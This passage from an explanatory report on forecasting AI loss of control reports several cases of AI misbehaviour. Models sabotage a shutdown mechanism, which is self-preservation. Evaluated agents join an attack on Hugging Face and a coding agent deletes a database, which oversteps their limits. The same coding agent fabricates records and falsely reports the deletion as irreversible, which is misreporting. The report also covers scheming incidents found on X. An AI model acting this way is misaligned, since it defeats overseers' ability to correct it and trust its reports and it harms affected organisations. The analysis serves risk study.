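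Small changes to a test can greatly change its results. IST describes experiments by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's older o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials. Telling models more clearly that shutdown took priority reduced the sabotage, but some models still sabotaged the mechanism.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents (58%) had joined the 11–13 July attack on the AI platform Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, so they didn't make 700 independent decisions. A modeller should therefore enter the attack as one event involving 700 agents. The 58% measures how widely the behaviour spread once it had started, and we can't infer from it how often such attacks start.

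For *Scheming in the Wild* (2026), the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a UK think tank, looked for incidents outside the laboratory by searching AI transcripts that people had posted on the social network X. It found nearly 700 related to scheming, meaning that an AI system covertly pursues goals its user didn't give it. The incidents spanned about six months to March 2026, and the monthly number rose almost fivefold over that period.

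These cases come from real use, which is a major advantage over tests. But the exposure is unknown, because people post a tiny and unrepresentative share of their conversations. If the use of agents doubled and users became two and a half times as likely to post strange behaviour, the number of posted cases would rise fivefold even if the agents behaved as before. The collection is more useful for learning what kinds of incident happen than for estimating how often they happen.

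### Seven warning indicators

Intelligence agencies have long had to warn of attacks whose frequency they couldn't estimate. During the Cold War, they drew up lists of things to watch for, such as troop movements. In February 2026, IST applied the method to loss of control and proposed seven indicators:

- scheming, or covertly pursuing goals while appearing to comply
- manipulation of vulnerable users or of operators
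- deception, by misstating or omitting key information
- self-preserving behaviour, such as avoiding shutdown or correction
- unauthorised acquisition of resources, such as extra permissions
- goal misgeneralisation, where a system learns a goal that works in training but causes harm elsewhere
- drift, or a gradual loss of safe behaviour after deployment

An indicator is something that could happen, and an indication is documented evidence that it did. IST finds indications of all seven indicators, but also writes that hard evidence of AI's potential for loss of control doesn't yet exist. The two statements are compatible only if the indications are weak evidence about the final outcome. A conditional probability would have to measure how strong that evidence is.

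IST's warning levels run from 0 to 5 and depend on where indications appear and how many appear together. Level 1 covers research and controlled evaluations, and Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use. Level 4 lists widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm.

The database deletion discussed earlier shows how hard the levels are to apply. It was an isolated incident, which suggests Level 2. But the coding agent also created over 4,000 fake user records and falsely claimed that the deletion couldn't be undone, and IST assigns the case three indicators. If meeting any one of the Level 4 criteria is enough, the case belongs at Level 4. One of the framework's authors told IST in an interview that moving from Level 3 to Level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse the situation. By that test, the case stays below Level 4.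 The July tests are also hard to classify because they were controlled evaluations that reached real organisations.

IST takes no position on the current level, but says that even a 5% probability of the worst case should make loss of control a national security priority. The 5% is a hypothetical threshold for action, not a forecast.

### What experts say when asked for a number

The largest survey comes from the research group AI Impacts. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The survey took place in 2023. Different participants received different versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species":

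| Cause in the question | Deadline | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | None | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | None | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances | Within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

The first two rows can't both be right. Any catastrophe caused by people's inability to control AI is also a catastrophe caused by AI, so the second probability should be no higher than the first, but its median is twice as high. Mentioning control probably raised the estimates by bringing a vivid scenario to mind. The 2022 edition had the same pair of medians, so chance in sampling is an unlikely explanation. The choice of average matters even more, since the mean in the first row is over three times the median.

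The question also combines extinction with disempowerment. A researcher who is certain that people will survive but expects them to lose all influence could give the same answer as one who expects everyone to die. Respondents must decide for themselves whether a rich population with no say in its future counts as "similarly" severe.

The Forecasting Research Institute took a narrower approach in its 2022 tournament, which Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues describe in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023). Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, with extinction defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. They also estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The superforecasters were people with excellent records on short-term questions about world events:

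| Outcome by 2100 | AI experts, median | Superforecasters, median |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.1% |

The experts' figure for extinction is about eight times the superforecasters'. Months of discussion, with rewards for persuading others, did little to narrow the gap. Neither forecast outcome includes disempowerment without mass death, so both questions would resolve as "no" if eight billion people were living comfortably in 2100 but had no say in any decision.

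Karger and colleagues also found that the format of a question can affect the answers more than who answers it. In a separate survey of the public, the median probability of extinction from AI was 2% when people answered in percentages, and about 1 in 30 million when they answered in odds and saw examples of very unlikely events, such as a death by lightning. Specialists may be less sensitive to the format, but they also have no experience of human extinction.

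Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) breaks the problem into six steps, each conditional on the ones before. All of them concern the period up to 2070:

| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build highly capable AI systems that plan and understand their situation | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than superficially attractive ones that seek power | 40% | 21% |
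| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The estimate in the fifth row is the closest of these to a probability of lost control, because it doesn't require anyone to die. But it covers only AI systems that take power against people's wishes, so it omits gradual disempowerment by obedient AI. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

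Breaking a forecast into steps shows where people disagree but doesn't resolve the disagreement. Reviewers who put their own numbers on Carlsmith's argument got overall probabilities from 0.00002% to more than 77%. The average of these estimates would depend mostly on which reviewers took part.

A good record on short-term questions does not settle who is right either. The tournament also asked whether an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. But the institute found in a 2025 follow-up that participants' short-term accuracy had no relationship to their beliefs about long-term risk.

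### Converting a forecast into a yearly rate

It is tempting to calculate a yearly rate from these forecasts. If p is the probability of at least one event in T years and the rate is constant, then

λ = −ln(1 − p) / T

For a 5% chance over 75 years, this is 0.0513 / 75, or about 0.07% a year. Here are the same calculations for the published medians and Carlsmith's original estimate, counting from the year of each forecast:

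| Forecast | Years | Constant yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 5% within 100 years | 100 | 0.05% |
| Tournament experts, 3% by 2100 | 78 | 0.04% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 0.38% by 2100 | 78 | 0.005% |
| Carlsmith, about 5% by 2070 | 49 | 0.1% |
| Grace and colleagues, 5% with no deadline | No limit | Can't be calculated |

These rates are for different outcomes, so their order doesn't show who is more worried about losing control.

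The bigger problem is that a constant rate contradicts the forecasts. At any constant rate above zero, an event becomes certain if one waits long enough. An AI researcher who believed in a constant 0.05% a year should therefore have answered 100% to the question with no deadline. The median answer was 5%, the same as for the question about the next 100 years. Different people answered the two versions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that researchers expect most of the risk to fall within those 100 years.

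Carlsmith's steps point the same way. His catastrophe can't happen before someone builds the systems in the first row, and he gives a 35% chance that this won't be possible by 2070. The risk is then close to zero at first, rises when such systems arrive and may fall later if people learn to make them safe. Here is an invented timeline that also adds up to 5% over 75 years:

| Period | Yearly rate in the timeline | Constant yearly rate |
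|---|---|---|
| First 10 years | 0.01% | 0.07% |
| Next 10 years | 0.40% | 0.07% |
| Last 55 years | 0.02% | 0.07% |

The constant rate is about seven times too high in the first decade and six times too low in the second. The earlier $2 million safeguard breaks even at one loss in 250 years (0.4% a year). Someone who used the constant rate would never buy it, even though on this timeline it breaks even in the second decade.

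A 5% forecast may also reflect uncertainty about how hard advanced AI will be to control. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that it is very hard to control, in which case there is a 50% chance of disaster in the 20 years after it arrives. Otherwise, the forecaster sees no danger. The overall probability is again 5%. If those 20 years pass safely, the chance that AI is very hard to control falls from 10% to about 5%. In a model with a fixed rate of 0.07%, the same 20 years would leave the rate unchanged.
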